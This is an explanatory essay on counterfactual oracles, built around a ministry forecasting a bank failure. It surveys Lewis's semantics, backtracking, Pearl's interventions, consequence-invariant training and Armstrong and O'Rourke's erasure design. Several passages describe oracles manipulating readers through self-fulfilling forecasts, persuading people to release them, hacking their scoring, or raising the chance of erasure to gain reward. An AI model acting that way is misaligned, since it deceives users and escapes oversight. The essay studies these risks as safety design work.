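But luck can also erase the effects of an event, which is why Lewis counted quasi-miracles, or remarkable coincidences, against a world. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, imagines walking along a cliff one day and playing football the next. If he had thrown himself off the cliff, there would have been a minuscule chance of his particles moving back to where they actually were. Without the rule about quasi-miracles, Lewis's ranking implies that if Williams had jumped, he would have played football the next day.

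The philosopher John Hawthorne objected to this rule in 2005 with the example of a monkey whose brain is in a state that would give it a 20% chance of producing a readable dissertation if it started typing now. Given that chance, it would be wrong to say that the monkey would type junk. But each exact sequence and timing of keystrokes that yields a dissertation is both improbable and remarkable, so each counts as a quasi-miracle. Lewis's revised ranking therefore makes every world with a dissertation more distant than the worlds with junk, which wrongly implies that the monkey would type junk.

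The bank also has a 20% chance of failing. Each specific way thousands of depositors could panic in the same week is improbable and arguably remarkable, so an oracle that used this ranking might forecast 0%.

Williams suggests that Lewis could reply that the dissertation would not surprise anyone who knew about the monkey's brain. But this reply explains counterfactuals by what well-informed people would find surprising, which is itself a counterfactual. Hawthorne also points out that the actual world is full of remarkable coincidences, such as the Sun and the Moon looking the same size from Earth. If such coincidences make a world more distant, then perhaps the two would have looked different sizes if someone had merely shifted a leg.

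Williams thinks the case against Lewis's version is strong. Williams's own measure of non-randomness, which Hájek criticises, handles the monkey example because atypical outcomes are so unlikely, even taken together, that they can make up only a tiny part of the 20%. An oracle can avoid the problem by using the chances directly, as Hájek does.

In *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, the physicists Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2025) adapt Lewis's first two priorities to quantum theory and calculate a probability instead of a verdict of true or false. They consider only antecedents in which a different measurement is chosen. Quantum theory treats that choice as coming from outside the system, so changing it breaks no law. They hold fixed everything the choice could not have influenced, including facts that nobody knows.

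In their example, Alice and Bob each measure one of a pair of linked particles in distant laboratories. Alice measures spin vertically and gets "up". She wonders whether she would have got "right" if she had measured horizontally. Bob measured along a diagonal, and Alice doesn't know his result, but her choice could not have affected it, so it stays the same. Given her "up", one of Bob's two possible results has a probability of about 85%. With that result, she would have had an 85% chance of "right", and with the other, 15%:

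0.854 × 0.854 + 0.146 × 0.146 = 0.75

If she ignored Bob, she would get 50%. The ministry's oracle could likewise hold the bank's hidden condition fixed and average over what it might be. But an analyst's attention is not a measurement setting, and Banerjee and colleagues say that extending the method to other antecedents is harder.

### Backtracking in a causal model

We can also keep a causal model's laws and change its past. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general method for doing this. Its models consist of equations, which serve as laws, and background variables, which stand for everything the equations don't explain. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the background variables as little as possible, whereas an intervention replaces an equation and keeps the background variables as they were.

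Their worked example has three variables, which we can label to fit the ministry. Let X be the strain on the banking system, Y the number of hours the analyst spends away from her desk, and Z the withdrawals from the bank in millions:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

Strain keeps the analyst in meetings, and both strain and her absence increase withdrawals. The U terms are the background. Suppose that on the actual Monday X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Then U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would withdrawals have been if she had been away for three hours and missed the answer?

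| How the third hour comes about | Strain | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: set Y to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: U_Y rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: U_X rises from 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: each rises by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

All three backtracking answers obey the equations, so the programmer needs a measure of closeness to choose between them. One option is to penalise the square of each background change, with a smaller penalty for variables that change easily. Let r be the variance allowed for U_X divided by the variance allowed for U_Y. Strain then accounts for a share r/(1 + r) of the extra hour, and the forecast is

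Z = 3 + r/(1 + r)

If both change equally easily, r is 1 and the forecast is 3.5. If strain is much harder to change, with r = 1/9, the forecast is 3.1. An oracle that ignored what happened on Monday and conditioned only on a three-hour absence would forecast 4.5, given the standard bell curves that von Kügelgen and colleagues assume for the background.

Dorr's microscopic changes correspond to a very small r. Dust in a smoke detector and stray thoughts in the analyst's head belong to U_Y, so she can be away longer without extra strain on the banks. But this works only if the model includes U_Y. If its equation were just Y = X, a longer absence would always mean more strain, and the oracle would describe a bank in worse trouble than the real one. If the antecedent contradicts the equations outright, backtracking gives no answer.

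Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that backtracking alone cannot reveal the direction of causation. If strain and absence always move together, backtracking gives the same answers whether strain causes absence or absence causes strain. The researchers regard backtracking and intervention as tools for different tasks, with backtracking better suited to diagnosis. The ministry wants to remove the effect of reading a forecast, so it has to know what causes what.

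### When people backtrack

*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) tested which method people use. Its 320 participants saw a device with four components, in which A switches on B and C, which operate D. In one version, either B or C is enough to run D, and all four are running. The question is whether D would have run if B had not. Someone who intervenes on B says yes, because C is still running. Someone who backtracks says no, inferring that A must have been off and therefore C and D were too.

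Earlier studies had found majorities on both sides. Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that this was due to the order of the questions, so they asked half of the participants about A first and the other half about D first. Across all versions of the device, these were the numbers whose answers fully matched each method:

| Order of questions | Backtracking | Intervention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
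| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

The order clearly mattered, though about half of the participants followed neither method consistently.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues later reanalysed these data in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. They built on a model by Lucas and Kemp in which background conditions can stay as they were or revert to their usual probabilities. In the version that best predicted the answers, people always backtrack and treat each earlier answer as settled about two-thirds of the time. Its average error on conditions left out of the fitting was 64.6, compared with 72.2 for the best version based on intervention.

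On this account, people who seem to intervene are backtracking to a cause they can't see, such as a fault inside B. Backtracking and intervention give the same result in this case (the second row of the withdrawals table), so these answers can't show whether someone has imagined a small miracle or an ordinary hidden cause.

The order effect is a reason for the ministry to be wary of relying on intuition. A designer who first asks why the answer went unread may imagine a tense week and a weaker bank, but may leave the bank's condition unchanged if they start by asking what happens to it.

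### When the programmer can simply choose

Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that ordinary speech can't settle the dispute between Lewis and Dorr, because people often hold neither the laws nor the past fixed. The physicist Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel. It sounds right that if he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster. That changes a law everywhere, even though an ordinary experimental error could have produced the same readings. Someone who throws a ball at 40 miles per hour might ignore gravity and say that the ball would take about 70 hours to get from New York to Los Angeles. People also discuss what Julius Caesar would have done in command in Korea without caring how he got there.

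They accept that the example of Frank's glass of water refutes the view that we always keep the exact past, but deny that it shows we always keep the laws. Suppose Nancy had announced that she was a witch and waved a wand, and Frank had flown around the room. It seems true that his career would then have been a mistake. But if we always kept the laws, L would still have been true, because freak gusts of air could have carried him without breaking any law.

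A defender of either side could exclude all these examples and stipulate a "standard" context in which the laws or the past must stay fixed. Holguín and Teitel allow this, but doubt that anyone would learn much about counterfactuals in general from the results.

That is a serious complaint against a philosophical theory, but it doesn't count against an oracle's instructions. The programmer can stipulate a world that suits the ministry, because the task isn't to discover what "if nobody read the answer" means in English. But sounding natural isn't enough to justify the choice, since many incompatible choices sound natural too. The choice has to be useful, which for the ministry means that the bank's books stay as they are and the staff have no reason to behave strangely.

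The stipulation must also be much more specific than "no miracles". That rule alone allows an answer of 20% if the analyst's sister calls, 28% if the fire alarm rings and 30% if a cosmic ray blanks the screen.

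## Set the outcome by intervention in a causal model

The phone call, the fire alarm and the cosmic ray are three ways of bringing about one fact, which is that nobody reads the answer. Causal modellers stipulate the fact itself and say nothing about how it came about. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the standard procedure. It uses the same kind of model as backtracking, with equations and background variables, and takes three steps:

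1. Use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background conditions.
2. Delete the equation for the variable in the antecedent and set that variable by hand.
3. Work out everything else from the remaining equations.

A small model of the ministry needs a background variable for whether the week is tense or calm, an equation for whether people read the answer, and another for whether the bank fails. As before, one week in four is tense, and if nobody reads the answer, the bank fails in 50% of tense weeks and 10% of calm ones. Suppose that on Monday morning the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight has jumped, which happens in 90% of tense weeks and 10% of calm ones.

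Over 400 weeks, the rate jumps in 90 tense weeks and 30 calm ones, so in the first step the chance that this week is tense rises from 25% to 75%. In the second step, the oracle deletes the equation for reading and writes "answer read = false" in its place. The third step gives

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

Only the lending rate counts as evidence here. An oracle that also treated the unread answer as evidence of a fire alarm would raise its probability of a tense week again, to 90%, and forecast 46%.

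Pearl's example shows why the first and third steps have to be separate. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence holds Kennedy's death fixed. The second uses the death only as evidence about the background and leaves open whether he dies. Similarly, once a bank has failed after a published warning, it is reasonable to say "if nobody read the warning, something else caused the failure", but that doesn't establish whether the warning caused it.

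### A small miracle inside the model

Deleting one equation leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. The week is just as tense and the bank's loans are just as bad, and then the analyst doesn't read an answer she would normally have read. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this deletion a "mini-surgery" and identifies it with Lewis's little miracle. The method also gives the expected answer about Nixon. Making him press the button changes only the equation for pressing, so the wire still works and the war follows.

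But the broken equation, "If the analyst is at her desk, she reads the answer", only summarizes how a ministry works, and a phone call could make it false without breaking a law of nature. The model contains no phone calls or neurons, so the dispute between Lewis and Dorr doesn't arise in it. Someone who uses it can believe in determinism or in chance, or have no opinion. The trouble with the physicist's question about the law L disappears too, because the intervention changes only the equation for reading and leaves L as it was.

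In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman adds a distinction that helps here. A causal model can be a theory of some part of the world or a specification for it. His example is a game in which the score is the sum of two dice. If someone throws two ones and scores 12, a theory of the game is wrong, but if the model is the game's specification, the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses causal models to specify AI systems. A programmer who specifies that the oracle must compute its forecast with "read" set to false hasn't claimed that such a week could occur. (Armstrong objects that a capable system may still look for strange explanations of the cut.)

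Pearl's method also supplies the measure of closeness and the rule for ties that were missing from the instruction to forecast the closest unread world. Lewis had described a procedure called imaging, which moves the probability of each world that the antecedent rules out to the closest worlds that remain. Pearl (2017) proves that an intervention does the same thing if worlds with the same past count as equally close and share the probability in proportion to what they already had. In the ministry's case, the probability of tense weeks in which people read the answer moves to tense weeks in which they don't, and half of that goes to weeks in which the bank fails. Nobody has to decide how many hours of matching history would offset a puzzled analyst, because the choice of variables now settles that.

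### Two copies of the week

Tom Everitt and colleagues used this approach in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* to show why a counterfactual oracle has no reason to cause a bank run. Their diagram is a twin network, a format that Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. It shows the actual week and the hypothetical week side by side with the same background, so either both are tense or both are calm. Only the actual week has an arrow from the answer to the world, representing depositors' reaction to the answer.

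The oracle's reward depends on its answer and on what happens to the bank in the hypothetical week. In the causal model, no arrow leads from a bank run in the actual week to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by causing one. Everitt and colleagues expect similar designs to remove bad incentives in many other systems.

The diagram shows what the oracle has an incentive to do, but someone still has to supply the hypothetical outcome, and the ministry observes only one week. Armstrong and O'Rorke get some of these outcomes by actually deleting answers. Holtman's oracle deletes them only inside its model. It uses data from the real world, called the learning world, to build a model called the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts what happens in the planning world and displays it to real people.

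With this method, the ministry never loses an answer it needs. But Holtman points out that the oracle must predict how people react to a blank screen when its data contain no blank screens. He suggests using occasions when people asked about something else and the answer told them nothing about the present question. For the ministry, these could be weeks when it asked about next year's tax revenue.

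Those weeks may be better than real blank screens in one way, because an analyst who gets the answer she asked for isn't puzzled and doesn't start rumours. But a ministry probably asks about a bank when it is worried about that bank, so weeks when it asked about tax revenue would be calmer than usual. If they were all calm, the raw failure rate would be 10%. To correct for this, the oracle would have to estimate the effect of an uninformative answer separately for tense and calm weeks, which it can't do without some data from tense ones.

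### One forecast for each announcement

Bengio and colleagues treat publication itself as the intervention. Their Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities, has one variable for each estimate that the system might release. That variable is separate from the Predictor's own estimate and can also take the value "no prediction". The Predictor must be able to say what would happen if someone set the variable to any given value. For the bank, with an illustrative figure added for a forecast of 50%, its answers might be:

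| What the system publishes | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| "15%" | 15% |
| "50%" | 60% |
| "95%" | 95% |

Each row is a separate question with a single correct answer, given the Predictor's starting assumptions and data, so the training target is unique. The figure on the right need not match the one on the left. For example, the Predictor can correctly predict that publishing 50% would lead to a 60% chance of failure.

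The difficulty arises only if the published figure also has to be accurate once people have read it. It must then satisfy

q = P(failure | do(published forecast = q))

Both 15% and 95% satisfy this condition, and in other cases no figure does. Bengio and colleagues keep the condition out of training and leave the choice among fixed points to separate, auditable code called the scaffold.

The system uses the first row of the table, an unread world, as a safety baseline. Before releasing a forecast, it compares the odds of harm if it releases the forecast with the odds if it releases nothing. With no forecast, the odds of failure are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. If it publishes 95%, they are 19 to 1, which is 76 times higher. When the logarithm of that ratio exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the forecast. But if depositors learn that the system has withheld a forecast about a certain bank,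 that news may push the true figure for the first row well above 20%.

The user also has to ask for the first row explicitly. If the question doesn't specify what the system publishes, the single correct answer is an average over all the rows, weighted by how likely each announcement is.

### Why the training matters as well

Asking about the first row determines which world the forecast describes, but not what habits the system picked up in training. Suppose developers train two versions of an oracle, publish forecasts from both, and keep the version whose forecasts come true more often. If one version leans towards alarming forecasts about shaky banks, its forecasts will cause runs and so come true. The developers would then have unintentionally selected a system for its effect on the world.

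To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the updates and the choice between versions must not reward or penalise a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset. If a published forecast causes a bank run, the run can go into a later dataset as an ordinary record, but it can't affect the score of the version that published the forecast. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of publication, as in the table.

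They also state the requirement mathematically. If a rearrangement of future events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart in the same way. This is meant to keep training from favouring one future over another that was equally likely to begin with.

Their example is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that chance, within limits of 25% and 75%. Publishing any forecast in that range makes it correct, so a Predictor can steer the marker anywhere and still be accurate. To bring the marker to +5 from any position, it would forecast 75% when the marker was left of +5 and 25% when it was right of +5.

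Swapping left and right leaves the prior probabilities unchanged in this example, so if a Predictor that satisfies the symmetry pushes right at −3, it must push left at +3. Steering towards +5 requires pushing right at both positions, so the symmetry rules it out.

The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, and that the property is hard to check by observing a system's behaviour. A bank failure is an even harder case than the number line, because failure and survival have different causes and probabilities, so no simple swap exchanges them. For the ministry, most of the protection probably comes from the rule against feeding consequences back into training.

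### Outputs mistaken for evidence

A system that doesn't influence depositors can still mislead itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on the records of an expert who opens one of two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert always knows which is which, so in the records the opened box always contains the prize.

The model now has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns a probability of 100% to the prize being in box 1. It gives the correct figure of 50% if it treats the choice as an intervention, because it then ignores the expert's reasons for choosing.

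An oracle that writes out its reasoning before giving a number could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from reports by analysts who knew whether the week was tense or calm, and who wrote "banks are short of cash" in every tense week and never in a calm one. The oracle imitates them without knowing which kind of week it is, so it writes that sentence a quarter of the time. If it then treats the sentence as evidence, it becomes certain that the week is tense and forecasts 50%. The rest of the time it forecasts 10%. The right forecast is 20% in both cases, since the oracle has learned nothing by writing.

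Ortega and colleagues also tested the effect over 20 rounds on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model chose the best arm 60% of the time. When the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled mostly on a wrong arm, in one case pulling it 19 times out of 20. When it treated those choices as interventions, it explored more and ended on the best arm in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure the effect well, but the box example makes the mechanism clear.

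The problem shrinks when other evidence already reveals the hidden facts. An oracle with full access to the banks' accounts would know that the week was tense, whatever it had written. Otherwise, the model has to learn to treat its own words differently from everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues do this by letting the model act, asking an expert what they would have done at that point, and training the model on the expert's reply. This needs an available expert who knows the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to make this distinction from old records alone as an open problem.

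Bengio and colleagues build the distinction into their design. Setting a published prediction may change the Predictor's estimates of future events, but never its estimates of past ones. The ministry's oracle needs the same rule for its working notes, because an instruction to assume that nobody reads the final answer doesn't cover them.

### Which variables and which arrows

The three steps give a definite answer only after someone has translated "nobody reads the answer" into a variable. *Decision theory*, an essay on Pearl's method, admits to sweeping this translation under the carpet. For the ministry, there are at least three candidates:

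| What the programmer sets | What happens next | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| The screen is blank | The analyst is puzzled, and rumours may start | 30% |
| Nobody learns the answer, and nobody misses it | The week goes on as normal | 20% |
| Depositors don't learn the answer | The ministry still reads it and arranges a loan | 5% |

In the last row, the ministry's reaction is part of the forecast, so the oracle again has some influence over whether its answer comes true. The middle row fits the ministry's purpose best. For that row, the model must contain a variable for whether anyone learns the answer, with no arrow from it to the staff's suspicions.

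The result of an intervention depends on the direction of the arrows as well as on the choice of variables. In the earlier example, tense weeks caused alarms, so making the alarm ring left the chance of failure at 20%. But suppose that evacuating the ministry when the alarm rings delays its payments to banks, which makes the week tense. The arrow then runs from the alarm to the tension, and making the alarm ring raises the chance of failure to 30%, the same as conditioning on it. The same 400 weeks of records fit both models. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about the boxes. If opening a box somehow put the prize in it, the model would be correct to assign probability 1 to the prize being in the box it chose.

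A modeller who leaves out the tension has a similar problem. In the records, the bank fails more often when the alarm rings, so a modeller with only those two variables might draw an arrow straight from the alarm to the failure. The resulting model would also give 30%.

The method also doesn't cover "unread for one reason or another" when the model has separate variables for the reasons. Pearl explains why with a story about three restaurants. Some diners have a bad meal at the first and wish they had told their taxi driver to take them to either of the others. Left to choose, drivers take 80% of customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the other two. The diners would seem to have had an even chance of each alternative, but the totals would be the same if 10% of drivers took everyone to the third restaurant and the rest took eight customers in nine to the first and one in nine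 to the second. If each of these drivers stopped going to the first restaurant, the diners would have a 90% chance of going to the second.

Pearl concludes that the question is incomplete until someone says how the driver would choose. An oracle that has to assume "a fire alarm or a phone call" has the same problem. The earlier figure of 20.8% depended on an extra assumption, that calls would stay nine times as common as alarms, which no equation in the model provided.

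### The same luck or fresh luck

Some of what happens to a bank is luck, or at least something no model can predict. The essay *What is a counterfactual* illustrates the problem with a dice game. To say how the game would have gone if a player had moved differently, we have to know whether the next throw would have had the same result or been a new random roll.

This doesn't affect a forecast made on Monday, because no chance outcome has been observed yet. It matters if the ministry later asks what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the oracle knows another bank's condition completely. The bank has a 15% chance of failing if the oracle publishes "no" and a 20% chance if nobody reads the answer. The oracle publishes "no", and the bank fails. Would it also have failed if nobody had read the answer?

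| How luck carries over | Chance that it would have failed unread |
|---|---|
| Same luck, and a "no" can save the bank but never ruin it | 100% |
| Same luck, and a "no" would save it in 20 weeks out of 100 and ruin it in 15 others | 0% |
| Fresh luck | 20% |

In the second row, the reassurance might calm depositors in some weeks and make the bank's managers complacent in others. All three rows agree with the 15% and the 20%, so we can't tell which is right from ordinary records, however many we have. Experiments don't help either. In Pearl's example, some patients recover after a treatment, and to find out how many would have recovered without it, doctors would have to go back and withhold it from the same people.

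Researchers have recently disagreed about this for language models, which calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then pick one at random. In 2025 Chatzi and colleagues, and separately Ravfogel and colleagues, published methods for finding what a model would have written if the prompt had been different. Both methods keep the luck fixed by attaching a random number to each option and reusing those numbers with the new prompt. This guarantees a property called counterfactual stability, under which an alternative can replace the actual output only if the new prompt raises its probability by a larger factor than the actual output's. This property gives the first row for the bank. Without a reader, failure becomes more likely and survival less likely, so a bank that failed would still have failed.

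In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Beckers argues that we can find out what a model might have written from a different prompt by running it again on that prompt, with new random choices. He models the choice of each word as truly random, so the actual run is no evidence of what the model would have written from the other prompt.

On a real computer, a deterministic program generates the random numbers, and it may start from something like the time of day. If we took that literally, the answer to "what would it have written if the prompt had been different?" could change when we added "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", which would be odd. Beckers therefore treats the program as a stand-in for real chance. He argues that the 2025 methods replace the model's own sampling process with one that makes stable counterfactuals easy to compute, so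 they neither take the program literally nor treat it as real chance.

The two approaches can give very different answers. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal chances under either of two prompts, and it picked 1 under one of them, stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 under the other. Beckers's rule gives that a chance of 1 in 1,000. He accepts that stability is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer test runs. But stability favours outputs that stay the same, which makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have altered it. He also shows how to add stability to his framework as an optional restriction.

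Fresh luck suits the ministry better because it requires only the ordinary probabilities, which the ministry has some hope of estimating. But the ministry shouldn't rerun the whole week. Rerunning a language model works because every word it writes depends on the whole prompt, whereas much of what happens in a banking week doesn't depend on the forecast. Under Beckers's general rule, anything whose causes stay the same keeps its actual outcome. If a large borrower defaulted on Tuesday for unrelated reasons, the default stays in the hypothetical week, and only events that depend on the forecast, such as depositors' withdrawals, get fresh luck.

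## Make the unread answer a rare event that really happens

An answer can go unread in reality, not just in the oracle's model. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle earns a reward only when this happens.

Suppose the ministry sets the device to hide one answer in 100. On Monday the oracle writes its forecast into a sealed memory, and the device randomly decides whether to hide it. In a typical week the device doesn't hide the forecast. The oracle gets a reward of zero, and the system shuts it down before the analyst opens the memory. In the rare week when the device hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. A program waits until Friday, looks up whether the bank has failed, and scores the forecast.

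The shutdown comes first because the design is meant to work even if the oracle is much smarter than its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. In this design, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anyone can read its answer.

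### Why the oracle forecasts the unread week

Let E be the erasure event, and let I_E equal 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and let S(F, o) be the score for an answer o under a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Its expected value has one part for the weeks with an erasure and one for the weeks without:

expected R = P(E) × (expected S given E) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

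If the oracle's answer can't change P(E), then P(E) is a fixed number, here 0.01. Multiplying every answer's expected score by 0.01 doesn't change which answer is best, so the oracle maximises its expected reward by maximising its expected score given an erasure. In weeks with an erasure, the answer can't affect the bank because nobody reads it.

With the squared penalty, S = −(F − o)². If the bank fails in a share m of unread weeks, then

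expected S given E = −m(1 − m) − (m − o)²

The oracle controls only the last term, which is zero when o = m. For the ministry's bank, m is 20% if the staff carry on as normal. Answering 20% gives an expected score of −0.16, while answering 95%, the forecast that starts a run, gives −0.72.

All this depends on the oracle being unable to influence whether its answer is erased. Suppose the score were 1 − (F − o)², which has the same best answer as the plain squared penalty but averages 0.84 for a forecast of 20%. An oracle that could raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 2% would double its expected reward, which is more than it could gain by improving its forecast. The plain squared penalty never gives a score above zero, so under it the oracle would gain by preventing erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke also have to assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring program.

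### An ordinary event with a known cause

An unread week of this kind needs no miracle, because some of the device's draws leave the answer unread. Since the device is the reason, the programmer doesn't have to decide whether a phone call or a flipped bit is closer to what actually happened.

When the oracle answers on Monday, it doesn't know how the draw will go, and there is a real 1% chance that nobody will read its answer, so it doesn't have to suppose anything false. The unread week becomes counterfactual only once the analyst receives the forecast, and Heitzig objects that the forecast then describes the wrong world.

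Conditioning and intervention also give the same forecast here. Of the 400 weeks in the earlier example, 100 were tense and 300 calm. A device that hid one answer in ten would pick about 10 tense weeks and 30 calm ones. The bank would fail in 5 of the tense weeks and 3 of the calm ones, which is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The fire alarm led to a forecast of 30% because it rang more often in tense weeks, but the device hides answers at the same rate in tense and calm weeks.

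Nervous staff could spoil this by switching the device off whenever banks were short of cash, because answers would then go unread only in calm weeks. An oracle that couldn't tell calm weeks from the others would then forecast 10%.

A random-number program on an ordinary computer is enough if the oracle can't predict its output. The dispute about determinism therefore doesn't matter much, because real physical chance isn't necessary. If the oracle could predict the output, in most weeks it would know that its reward would be zero whatever it wrote, and it would have no reason to prefer an accurate answer to a harmful one.

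### Company number 20

In the experiment where Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network on 26 fictional companies, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i if nobody sees the prediction. Company 20 is therefore the one on course for 6, which made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A prediction o that stayed correct after publication would have to satisfy

o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o

The only solution is 10.5, and a network that learned from published predictions would drift towards it. If it published a prediction of 6 and the outcome was 7.8, then published 7.8 and the outcome was 8.88, its predictions would keep rising until they reached 10.5.

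This is an early toy result. The network only had to learn 26 numbers and had no way to represent the investors who read its predictions, so it could not have tried to manipulate them. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two kinds of week, but gives little evidence of how a system that understood its readers would behave.

Armstrong later simulated a case in which the oracle had more to exploit. The outcome was a function of the announced number, with two fixed points. Armstrong also gave a perfect score to announcements very close to 2.5, to represent an oracle that had hacked the system or tricked its users. An oracle that tried 101 possible announcements found 2.5 and stayed there. One that ignored its own influence and kept announcing the average of past outcomes ended at the higher fixed point in 69% of 1,000 runs and got stuck at the bottom of the scale in the rest.

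The counterfactual oracle learned only from the one turn in ten when a zero replaced its prediction. It quickly settled on the average outcome for those turns and gained nothing from the hack, which doesn't work when nobody sees the answer. But this oracle, too, was just a running average, and there appears to be no published test of the design on a large language model.

### Predicting the next observation

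Armstrong also worked out a version that needs no reward. The oracle reads past observations and its own past predictions, then predicts the next observation. The mark e shows where an erasure took place. Before each new prediction, the oracle assumes that the next mark will be e, whether or not the answer will go unread.

The ministry's history would be a list of weekly forecasts and what happened to the bank, with e beside a few of them. If the set-up leaks nothing, then

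P(outcome | history, e, prediction)

is the same for every prediction, so there is one best answer. The ministry could also compare the forecasts with and without the mark. If the oracle gave 20% with it and 95% without it, that would be a warning that publishing the forecast could do a lot of damage.

Language models already predict what comes next, so they suit this version. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests having a model predict a world in which people have committed in advance not to look at its output if a truly random number comes out a certain way. But the model has to treat the number as truly random, and observations alone can't guarantee that it will. Suppose its input includes a ministry record of a random draw that hid the forecast. A ministry that hid the forecast because it was alarming could produce the same record. If the model gave weight to that possibility,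 it would treat the missing forecast as a sign of trouble at the bank, just as it might treat the fire alarm.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the system has selected the question for training. A program measures the distance between the oracle's hidden answer and the actual outcome, and the training method adjusts the network to reduce that distance. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so the oracle can eventually adapt when conditions change.

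Most of that is standard supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, but the examples are chosen in an unusual way. Developers normally collect their data first, train the system and then put it to use. Paul Christiano notes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that such data can go out of date and can contain accidental patterns that don't hold in later cases. He proposes picking training cases at random from the ones the system handles in use, after it has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be picked, it can't behave well only in those. Christiano considers this more than most systems need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographically secure random-number generator for it.

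For the ministry, this guarantee covers how the oracle answers, but not whether its answers come true after people have read them.

Dai's reading also avoids a problem with the zero reward. A perfect maximiser would ignore the zeros it gets in read weeks, but a system that learns by trial and error might not. With the score 1 − (F − o)², a forecast of 20% averages 0.84 in unread weeks and a forecast of 50% averages 0.75. If the learner averages in 99 zeros for every scored week, that gap of 0.09 shrinks to 0.0009 and is lost in random variation. The plain squared penalty is worse, because its highest possible score is zero, so every answer that people read gets a perfect score. Neither problem arises if read weeks trigger no update.

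### How often to hide the answer

With one question a week and a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle would get feedback about once every two years. At 50% it would learn every other week, but the ministry would lose half its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes say this kind of training could be expensive and time-consuming, and that it wastes some opportunities to learn.

Critics of the paper worried that an oracle learning this slowly might produce a dangerously persuasive message before it had learned anything useful. The reply was that a random string of text is extremely unlikely to persuade anyone, and nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such messages. Developers could also train it on historical data first and use erasures to keep it up to date. One critic thought this left little more than the usual practice of training a system and then deploying it. That seems too harsh, since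 the oracle would still get regular corrections from the questions it is asked in use.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another way to speed things up, which is to ask many questions under a single draw:

R = I_E × (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)

A ministry that asked about 200 banks every Monday would get 200 scores from one erasure. Because the scores would all come from the same week, the oracle would learn less from them than from 200 scores from separate weeks, but far more than from a single score.

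The ministry also has to accept losing about ten answers in every 1,000, and one of those could be the warning it most needed. It can't make exceptions for important cases, because the oracle would then learn only from unimportant ones. In the comments on *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition for good questions to ask an oracle, someone proposed "erasure insurance" to compensate users who lost an answer. That works well for an investor, but a payout large enough for the ministry to rescue the bank would change the outcome the oracle is predicting.

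### Questions that a program can score

After an erasure, the scoring program works without human help, so the question needs an outcome the program can look up. The relevant event also has to happen when the answer goes unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, a ministry that wants to know whether a loan would save the bank has to be willing to make such loans in some weeks when the answer goes unread.

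*Contest* applies this to choosing among a million research projects. The funder commits that, if the oracle's answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival.

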